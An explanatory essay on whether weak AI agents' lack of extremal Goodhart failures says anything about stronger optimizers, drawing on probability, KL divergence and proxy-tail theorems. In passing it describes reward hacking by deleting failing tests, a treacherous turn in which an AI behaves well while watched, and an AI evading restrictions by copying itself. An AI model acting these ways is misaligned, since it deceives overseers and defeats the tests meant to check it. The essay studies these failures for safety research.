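# Whether the absence of extremal Goodhart in weak agents is evidence about stronger optimizers

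## What extremal Goodhart is and why weak agents might not show it

Goodhart's law is best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, saying that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Attempts to express the adage mathematically are recent.

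Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers can rarely optimize what they care about directly. Their *true goal* may be for a model to give helpful and accurate answers, but they optimize a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for that goal. Having people judge every answer is expensive, so developers of language models often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the proxy. *Extremal Goodhart* is the failure in which optimization drives the proxy to extreme values, where its usual link with the true goal breaks down. If today's AI agents seldom fail in this way, that may be evidence that later, stronger ones will seldom do so either. How good that evidence is depends on what kind of failure this is and on how strongly today's agents optimize.

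### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set them out more carefully in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A basketball coach who uses height as a proxy for ability could run into all four.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the coach who selects for height also selects for the difference between height and ability, so the tall recruits turn out worse than their height suggested. In *causal* Goodhart, the coach raises the proxy without improving ability, such as by putting the team in high heels. In *adversarial* Goodhart, players who know the rule lie about their height. In *extremal* Goodhart, the coach recruits the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, who reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

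Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy, but it is fairly harmless. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true goal plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Each extra unit of proxy then adds, on average, Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)) units of the true goal, or half a unit if the variances are equal. The true goal rises by less than the proxy, but it still rises, so the option with the highest proxy score remains the best bet. Under extremal Goodhart this no longer holds, and further selection can make things worse.

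Not every proxy failure is extremal Goodhart. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug gets a high score by defeating the purpose of the score. This is *reward hacking*, and an agent can do it with very little optimization if the shortcut is easy to find. A record could therefore contain plenty of reward hacking but no extremal Goodhart.

### Model insufficiency and change of regime

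Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot act on the true goal and so admits only states of the world whose proxy value is at least some threshold *c*. In this model, raising *c* means selecting harder. They distinguish two ways a high threshold can lead to extremal Goodhart.

In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is based on a simplified version of the true goal. The simplification is accurate enough in the region where it was fitted, because the terms it omits are negligible there, but those terms dominate further out. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If the longer answer is always the better one in a reward model's training data, the reward model will learn that length is good, and optimizing against it will produce longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

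Suppose the proxy is x and the true goal is x − 0.01x³. The gap between them is 0.01 at x = 1 and 0.08 at x = 2, so anyone with slightly noisy data from that range would reasonably drop the cubic term. As x grows, the true goal rises more and more slowly until it peaks at about 3.8 near x = 5.8, where its slope, 1 − 0.03x², reaches zero. It then falls to zero at x = 10 and −60 at x = 20, while the proxy keeps rising, even though neither the formula nor anything else about the world has changed.

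In a *change of regime*, by contrast, the process that links the proxy and the true goal is different in the extreme region. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a boundary, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. In one of their examples, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the range it was designed for, so readings near the maximum go with more damage than the earlier pattern would suggest. In another, the relation between wind speed and altitude changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that fits well at lower altitudes may be wrong there.

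The difference matters for evidence from weak agents. The cubic term has a measurable effect even at modest values. At x = 3, the true goal already falls 9% short of the proxy, so an observer who could measure the true goal precisely would have some warning. In the simple model of regime change, the second constant has no effect before the boundary, so even a million observations there would not narrow down its value.

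### Measures of optimization strength

How far into the extremes an optimizer gets depends on its *optimization strength*, or how hard it selects for a high proxy score. There are several measures of optimization strength, and they do not always agree.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. The measure is the base-two logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If one in a million outcomes ranks that high, the process scores about 20 bits. The measure is simple, but it depends on the choice of baseline distribution over outcomes.

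For language models the natural baseline is the *base model*, the model before anyone optimizes it against a reward. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new distribution of outputs q has moved from the base model's distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log [ q(y) / p(y) ].

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simple case in which someone keeps sampling from the base model until an output lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the base model, so three nats correspond to keeping about one output in 20, and ten nats to about one in 22,000.

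The easiest way to apply a known amount of selection is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The number n measures the strength of selection, and researchers usually convert it to a KL divergence from the original model with the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, though much of the literature had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most make the output always 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include repeats.

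We can apply the conversion to the cubic example to see roughly how large the distances are. We assume x follows a standard normal distribution among the base model's outputs. The values of x below are approximate averages for the winning draw.

| Draws (n) | KL by the formula, in nats | Proxy x of the winner | True goal at that x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
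| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| about 140 million | 17.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| about 7 × 10²² | 52 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who stopped at 60,000 draws would have seen the true goal improve at every step. The turn comes only after more than a hundred million draws, and the example has a perfectly smooth goal and no hidden boundary. (A different constant in front of the cubic term, or a distribution with more extreme values, would move the turn a long way in either direction.)

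Best-of-n optimizes slowly, since its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself in many small steps towards higher reward, can go further. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. But reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing the proxy score, while a small, well-aimed change can raise the score with little KL. They suggest the proxy score as another measure, and the two methods looked more alike when compared that way.

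None of this captures the *breadth of policies searched*. An agent with three possible actions cannot do anything very strange to raise its score. If the same agent is given a bank account and an internet connection, the best available plan by the same proxy may be quite different, even without further training. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats this as central to the problem: the optimum over a narrow set of options can be good for people while the optimum of the same criterion over a wider set is terrible. An AI that maximizes smiles will please its users as long as pleasing them is the only way it can produce smiles.

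### Why mild selection stays out of trouble

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that the breakdown may not be visible under weak optimization. As a rough rule, it says, the four variants appear in order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. On that ordering, an agent could show regressional Goodhart for years without ever showing extremal Goodhart.

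They also describe quantilization, which gives a simple bound on the damage. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of some trusted distribution, ranked by proxy score, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. If the proxy's average error over the whole distribution is at most c, its expected overestimate after selection is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the selected fraction. Selecting the top fraction f produces a KL divergence of log(1/f) nats from the trusted distribution, so the bound grows exponentially with KL. It is about 20c at three nats and 22,000c at ten. Most proxies presumably do much better than this worst case. Still, the bound is a reason to think mild selection among familiar outputs should be fairly safe even with a flawed proxy, and that reason weakens as selection gets stronger.

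In this discussion, a *weak agent* selects less hard on a given proxy than a *strong optimizer* does, and neither term refers to general ability. The agents of late 2026 are highly capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. Yet such an agent may select only mildly on any one proxy. Suppose its proxy is a suite of software tests. A program that passes is astronomically improbable among random strings of characters, so by Yudkowsky's measure with that baseline, the agent is an enormously powerful optimizer. But the same program may be quite ordinary among those that a good base model, trained on human code, would write anyway, and selecting it may take hardly a nat of optimization. The second comparison matters more here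 because the proxy was validated on ordinary programs. Conversely, a crude search with no understanding can be a very strong optimizer if it tries a billion candidates against one score.

### Failure without deceit

Extremal Goodhart is easy to confuse with a different worry, that an agent behaves well only because it knows people are watching. The Arbital entry distinguishes the two semi-formally by what the programmers and the AI each expect. In "more options, more problems", both correctly expect good results from the AI's current plan, and the trouble begins later, when a wider set of options brings a new optimum. In a *treacherous turn*, the AI already expects its plan to lead to an outcome the programmers would hate, while they expect a good one, and it conforms in the meantime so that they won't interfere.

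The philosopher John Danaher has defended testing with what he calls the safety test objection, which is that engineers can try an AI out in a constrained environment before they release it. Yudkowsky's reply, quoted in *Context disaster*, concerns the treacherous turn. Someone who fears that a business partner may be a con man can't find out by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because a con man with ten billion dollars at stake on Wednesday would hand them over as readily as an honest man. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable it is that he hands over the bills if he is honest than if he is a con man, is close to one.

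That reply does not apply directly to extremal Goodhart, because nobody is choosing what the testers see. A test that pushed the agent far enough up the proxy would expose the failure, if there is one. Clean results can therefore be evidence, which is stronger the further the tests pushed the agent.

### Two readings of a clean record

Researchers can deliberately produce extremal Goodhart by optimizing hard against a fixed reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. People disagree about how often agents show it in ordinary use, and about what it would imply for stronger optimizers if they seldom do.

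The reassuring explanation is that weak agents seldom fail because their proxies are good, or because the region where the proxies break is small or very remote. This is a real possibility. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "benign" regime in which optimization stays useful however strong it gets, because extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. In that regime, a stronger optimizer would do better.

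On the other reading, the agents have not optimized hard enough to show whether extremal Goodhart would occur. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has two results that fit this reading closely. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the designers have conveyed an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But however little information they have conveyed, some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. Someone who observed only the constrained agent would therefore see the proxy working.

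Both readings predict that we would see no extremal Goodhart in weak agents, so the question is whether anything in the evidence, or in how people gathered it, makes one reading more probable.

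## How much a clean record can show: the probability reasoning

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to a common reply to clean safety records. Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) analyses such cases with the likelihood ratio. An observation supports whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and finding nothing is an observation like any other. If biologists would be more likely to find a fossil intermediate between two species if the species shared an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor. It may be very weak evidence, though, because few organisms leave fossils and biologists have dug up only a small part of those that exist, so the search would probably have failed either way.

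Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone nets only fish longer than ten inches and concludes that the lake has no small ones. If small fish slip through the holes in the net, the catch would look the same whether or not the lake had any, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one. Weak agents may be like this net, reaching only the ordinary part of the proxy's range.

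### The reach of a test

Let T be the hypothesis that a proxy has a destructive tail, meaning a region of extreme scores where further optimization badly damages the true goal. The *reach* of a test, r, is the probability that the test would have entered that region if it exists. To keep things simple, we assume that entering the region always produces a visible failure, and that nothing else produces a failure of that kind. A clean result then has probability 1 − r if the tail exists and probability 1 if it does not. For someone who gave T a probability of p beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

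P(T | clean) = p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p) ].

A clean test with a reach of 5% lowers the probability of a destructive tail from 50% to about 49%. A clean test with a reach of 90% lowers it from 50% to about 9%.

| Reach of the test | Likelihood ratio in favour of no tail | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 9.5% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
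| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

People who start with very different probabilities will still disagree after seeing the same test result, but if they agree on the test's reach, they should agree on how much the result changes the odds. Often they disagree about the reach, and I suspect this explains more of the dispute over today's agents than their different starting probabilities do. Someone unsure of the reach can use an average. If 5% and 90% seem equally likely, the effective reach is 47.5%, and a clean result lowers a 50% probability to about 34%.

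A test with low reach may still be well worth running, even though a clean result from it is weak evidence. If the odds that the tail exists are even and the test has 5% reach, there is a 1 in 40 chance of a failure, which would make the tail practically certain. The other 39 times in 40, the result is clean and belief in the tail barely changes.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if observers can miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical trials, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report of none. If a test has a reach of 90% but its observers would notice only half of the failures, the effective reach is 45%, and a clean result lowers a 50% probability to 35% instead of 9%. Extremal Goodhart failures are easy to miss because the proxy score looks excellent when they happen,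 so observers can detect them only by measuring the true goal separately.

### Why a thousand runs may be worth one

Repeating the test would make up for low reach if each run had its own independent 5% chance of entering the bad region. Sixty clean runs would then have a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, if the tail existed, and seeing them would lower a 50% prior probability that it exists to about 4%. A thousand clean runs would all but rule it out.

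But the 5% may instead express doubt about where the region lies. Suppose there is a probability s that it lies within the range of weak agents at all, and that if it does, each run enters it with probability q. The reach of n runs is then

s × [ 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ],

which never exceeds s, however large n is. If s is 5% and any run would enter a region within range, the first clean run lowers even odds to 48.7% and the next 999 leave them there. If q is smaller, repetition helps for a while, up to the same ceiling.

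*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of how a shared cause makes such calculations wrong. A hidden variable, fixed for a whole series of attempts, determines whether they all succeed or all fail. If it is favourable 1% of the time, any single attempt has a 1% chance of success. Someone who assumes the attempts are independent will put the chance of two successes in a row at one in 10,000, when it is one in 100.

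Medical researchers meet the same problem when they treat a patient more than once. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reviews trials in which children received repeated applications of a dental varnish and none had an adverse event related to it. Because there were no reactions, the researchers could not estimate how strongly one child's reactions would be correlated, so they calculated upper limits on the risk for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For a hypothetical 1,000 children with four applications each, the upper limit on the risk per application is about 0.075% at a correlation of 0, 0.19% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 1. At a correlation of 1, a child who tolerates the first application will tolerate them all, so only the number of children affects the limit. For extremal Goodhart, an entire level of optimization strength may correspond to one child,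 and each run at that level to one of that child's applications.

### The rule of three and what it assumes

If n independent trials each have a failure probability of p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact upper limit on p by setting this probability equal to the error one is willing to accept, usually 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, one can be 95% confident after n independent trials with no failures that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. For 100 trials it gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%.

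The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. After ten trials without a failure, the exact limit is still 26%, even if the treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes the rule's use in drug regulation, warns that it can make unobserved effects seem more frequent than they are. Even a low limit can allow many failures if a system is used often enough. A million chatbot conversations without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

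All this assumes that the trials are independent and that future cases have the same failure probability as past ones. More sophisticated methods need similar assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated. A developer runs an agent on tasks drawn from its expected use and marks each failure as familiar or new. After every session, the method gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the developer keeps checking it and stops as soon as it looks low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than standard estimators. But the tasks must be independent draws from the agent's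 future workload, or differ from it in a known way, and the agent must stay the same throughout.

Even for a single agent, the same clean record may support very different conclusions about deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, and it fails all ten attempts at every one. From this record, we can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1% over a limited number of deployment attempts. That number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

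This is because the risk grows at different rates in the two cases. When each milestone has a small success probability p, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by sixteen. Both results also assume that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent never does better at a milestone in deployment than in the prepared test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test does not check it.

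### More draws from the same system

Someone might extrapolate a clean record from a few thousand uses of a system to billions of uses of the same system, or from one system to a stronger one. Statistics is much more useful for the first extrapolation.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that do not occur in a small evaluation. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than only whether it produced a failure. A jailbreak attempt that fails every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

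Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer queries.

As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then elicit the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

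For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast the worst case from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted worst-case probability.

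A forecast that is within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a count of zero failures. But the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same generator, and the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, but the queries it forecast from were even more similar to the ones it forecast. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict risks in the remaining 70%. The set contained 25 paraphrases each of 309 queries, so a random split would have put versions of nearly every query on both sides.

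The forecasts have been less accurate on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They attribute such errors to two assumptions, that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the evaluation includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

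Their navigation experiment shows how the second assumption can fail. An agent crosses a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. An evaluation of 96 layouts will usually include none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 will include about three. Results from the safe layouts are weak evidence of what the agent does among traps, so extrapolating from them gives a forecast for a world without traps. This resembles the change of regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but here the rare condition is part of the task, whereas in extremal Goodhart the agent reaches it through optimization.

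Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, however small the KL divergence between the evaluation and deployment distributions, the gap between their worst cases can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is large enough. Two distributions with a small KL divergence give similar probabilities to common cases, but they can still differ completely on very rare ones.

### A different, stronger system

Yudkowsky compares the second extrapolation to using draws from one barrel to predict draws from another. Independent random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about further draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B. In this analogy, an AI's behaviour while it is weak comes from barrel A, and its behaviour once it is strong comes from barrel B.

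Stated this generally, the argument might seem to rule out ordinary induction as well. Next year's electrons are, strictly, a different barrel from last year's, yet nobody expects their mass to change. Yudkowsky accepts this, and he accepts that draws from A can tell us something about B if the two are alike. He therefore needs a specific reason to think that the barrels differ in a way that matters, and the condition he calls "more options, more problems" is meant to supply one.

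Under that condition, the best policy in the AI's early, narrow set leaves people better off than if they had never switched the AI on, but the best policy by the same criterion in its later, wider set leaves them worse off. These facts do not conflict, because they concern different policies.

Imagine an AI that manages irrigation on a farm and scores itself by this season's harvest. If it controls only the timing of the sprinklers, its best policy may be to water at night, which saves water and pleases the farmer. If it also controls the pumps and has a budget for drilling, the best policy by the same score may be to drain the aquifer. After ten years of sensible watering, the farmer would have good evidence about how the AI manages sprinklers, but almost none about whether the harvest is a good enough measure for an AI that can drill.

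Weak systems still provide some evidence about strong ones. The argument shows that a clean record in weak systems doesn't guarantee that proxies will hold up in strong ones, but it doesn't show that they will fail. Developers have also observed successive generations of models, each with more options than the last. If proxies generally hold up as options widen, that is evidence that they will hold up the next time too.

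But if we want to know whether increases in strength break proxies, each increase is one trial, and the millions of runs at each level add little. Suppose there have been ten increases, all clean. The rule of three is too crude for so few trials, but the exact 95% upper limit is 26%, so the record would be compatible with a one-in-four chance that the next increase breaks the proxy. Even that limit is optimistic, because it treats the ten increases as independent and the next one as typical of the series.

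Developers can avoid part of this extrapolation by testing the stronger system itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on contexts taken from real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. The researchers checked the method on launches in the GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulations correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time.

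This is an encouraging result for a case between the two extrapolations. The model is new, so we don't have to guess its behaviour from an older model's. But the conversations are from people using earlier models. If a more capable model leads users to hand over longer tasks or wider permissions, the old conversations will not include them, and those are the settings where a wider set of options would matter.

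### Which claim is under test

Whether a clean record counts against "Goodhart's law" depends on which version of the law is meant. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The paper calls this the weak version because it only concerns what happens in the limit. We can state the same distinctions for less drastic failures, using "dangerous" to mean whatever level of harm is in question.

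- The *weak version*: for every misspecified goal, there is some level of optimization that is dangerous.
- The *uniform version*: there is some level of optimization that is dangerous for every misspecified goal.
- A *quantitative version* says how much optimization a given goal can withstand before the results become dangerous, and how this depends on the quality of the specification.

The first two versions differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but they make different predictions. Under the weak version, each goal can have its own dangerous level, and a careful specification might raise that level far above anything an AI will ever reach. The uniform version says there is a single level at which every imperfect specification is dangerous.

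A clean result at low strength can't contradict the weak version, because the dangerous level may always be higher than the one tested. It can lower the weak version's probability a little, but only to the extent that supporters expected the dangerous level to be low. For the uniform version, clean results can rule out particular levels. If one misspecified goal causes no harm at some strength, that strength is not dangerous for all misspecified goals, though a higher one might be.

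Weak agents provide real information about quantitative versions of the extremal Goodhart hypothesis. Suppose someone is certain that a proxy becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, and thinks that level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 50 nats of KL divergence from the base model. An agent then reaches 5 nats without harm. The probability that the dangerous level lies below 10 nats falls from 20% to 11%, so the next step looks considerably safer. The probability that it lies below 50 nats stays at 100%. A developer can therefore reasonably cite the clean record to justify going to 10 nats, but not to show that the proxy is sound at any strength.

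The weak version is also compatible with AI never causing such a disaster, because people may never reach the dangerous levels. Kovarik and colleagues present it as something that even people sceptical of AI risk could accept. If so, the disagreement is about quantities, and the weak version alone does little to settle it.

### Are informative models too complex to study?

Kovarik and colleagues argue that, for extinction, it may be impossible to settle the quantities in a simplified model, where researchers can safely optimize as hard as they like. They begin with an imaginary dispute over a moon rocket. Bob predicts that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test his prediction, however precise it is otherwise, because it leaves out the motion his argument depends on.

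They apply the same approach to a standard argument for extinction risk. According to that argument, we will specify our values imperfectly, and an AI with a misspecified goal will have reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources. If it went far enough, people would not survive. The argument adds that a powerful AI in the real world will have many ways around any restriction.

Each step implies a requirement for an informative model. Human concepts such as "happy" or "harm" cannot be basic elements of the model, as they would be if the AI had two buttons marked "help" and "harm". Almost everything in the environment must be modifiable, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The AI must also have at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents it can influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the modifiable world, or possibilities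 the designer did not know about. Finally, the model's builders must have seriously tried to make it accurate.

Many familiar test environments have no outcome that could represent the catastrophe in question. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, a crash might stand for the captain's death, but nothing represents the extinction of humanity. Because the game can't reach such an outcome, a clean result there has a likelihood ratio of one with respect to this argument, as with Eddington's net. Adding a square marked "catastrophe" to a simple grid world doesn't help much, because the designer can just penalize the AI for entering it, which avoids the difficulty of specification that the argument is about.

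Each of these requirements makes a model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model satisfying all of them would be too complex for anyone to find its optimal strategies and prove them optimal. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI, which may itself be dangerous. So researchers might be unable to detect the danger, if there is one, with current scientific methods.

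I think the argument succeeds against one inference, from the lack of a rigorous demonstration of extinction risk to the safety of AI. If informative models are beyond our ability to analyse, we would lack such a demonstration whether or not the risk was real. It doesn't give any positive reason to believe in the risk, and Kovarik and colleagues say that they take no position on it. (Whether such a hypothesis is then unfalsifiable is a further dispute.)

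The general conclusion, that the requirements together make analysis impossible, is weaker because it is a conjecture, which Kovarik and colleagues support with examples. They acknowledge that a model too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments, and that researchers may be able to divide the question into parts and study each in a manageable model. In the rocket story, for example, a crude model with a moving Moon and a rocket of known speed would do much to settle Bob's argument without simulating the whole flight.

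Extremal Goodhart is one such part. A model can show that a proxy and a true goal diverge under strong optimization without including extinction, self-copying or ways around restrictions. The cubic example shows this in one line of algebra, and Gao and colleagues showed it with language models. Simple models can therefore reveal the mechanism, but they are much less informative about how strong optimization would have to be for it to appear in a real agent, because that depends on how often extreme errors occur in the agent's actual proxy.

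## What mathematics says about proxy tails that have not been sampled

We can use mathematics to work out which kinds of proxy tail would make strong optimization useless or harmful, and whether those tails would look different from harmless ones at modest scores. But we can't use it to find out what a proxy's tail is actually like beyond the point a weak optimizer has reached.

As in Gao and colleagues' simple case, let the proxy score U be the true value V plus an error X, but now with an error of any shape:

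U = V + X.

An output can score highly because it is good, because it has a large error in its favour, or both. Selecting for high scores favours the most probable of these combinations, so the result depends heavily on how quickly large errors become rare. *Light-tailed* errors, such as normally distributed ones, become rare at least exponentially fast. *Heavy-tailed* errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, as financial returns do. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(at) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a > 0.

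### Why the shape of the error decides the outcome

Suppose half of a base model's answers are right (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and the error is independent of V. An answer that scores 6 is either a right answer with an error of 5 or a wrong answer with an error of 6. The odds that it is right are therefore the error's probability density at 5 divided by its density at 6.

If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, those odds are about 245 to 1. Under a Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, they are 2.7 to 1 at every score above 1. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail, in which an error of 6 is about half as common as an error of 5, so the odds are 1.9 to 1 and approach 1 to 1 at higher scores.

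| Proxy score | Chance the answer is right: normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

In all three cases, selection would help an optimizer that only reached scores of about 2. At those scores, the heavy-tailed proxy even looks slightly better than the Laplace one.

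In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for true values that have an upper limit. With independent normal error, best-of-n approaches the best possible value as n grows. With exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the base model's average and the best value. With heavy tails, it eventually returns to the base model's average, so if selection helps at all, some finite n is best. For the Student's t example above, they calculate a best n of 11.

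### The theorems on selection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems for true values without an upper limit. They model optimization as accepting only outputs whose proxy score is at least t, and study how the average true value changes as t increases. Both theorems assume that X and V are independent.

*Heavy-tailed error.* Suppose V has a finite mean, X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1. Then

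E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

The proof splits the possible values of V into four regions. In the central region, V is moderate and X supplies nearly all of the score. X's tail is so flat there that the probability of reaching t barely depends on V, so V keeps its original distribution. The other three regions are negligible. A very negative V would need an even larger X to reach t. A fairly large V together with a fairly large X would require two rare events at once, and a V large enough to reach t alone is much rarer than an X that large.

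*Light-tailed error.* If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → ∞.

Here each further unit of error is harder to get than the last. No matter how rare high values of V are, the next unit of score eventually becomes more likely to come from V than from error.

Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for the case in which the proxy score rises without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the base model's. The name is a little misleading, because the true value only returns to its starting point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification the mechanism is regressional, since the error is the same kind of noise at every score. The earlier calculation made regressional Goodhart look fairly harmless because it assumed normal distributions. With a heavy-tailed error, very high scores carry no information about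 the true value.

### Large errors at a small KL divergence

Developers often train language models with a *KL penalty*, a term that charges the model for moving away from the base model, in the hope that a nearby policy will be a safe one. For heavy-tailed proxies, Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope has no general basis. Let Q be the distribution of proxy scores under the base model. If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with

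mean(P) > M and KL(P‖Q) < ε.

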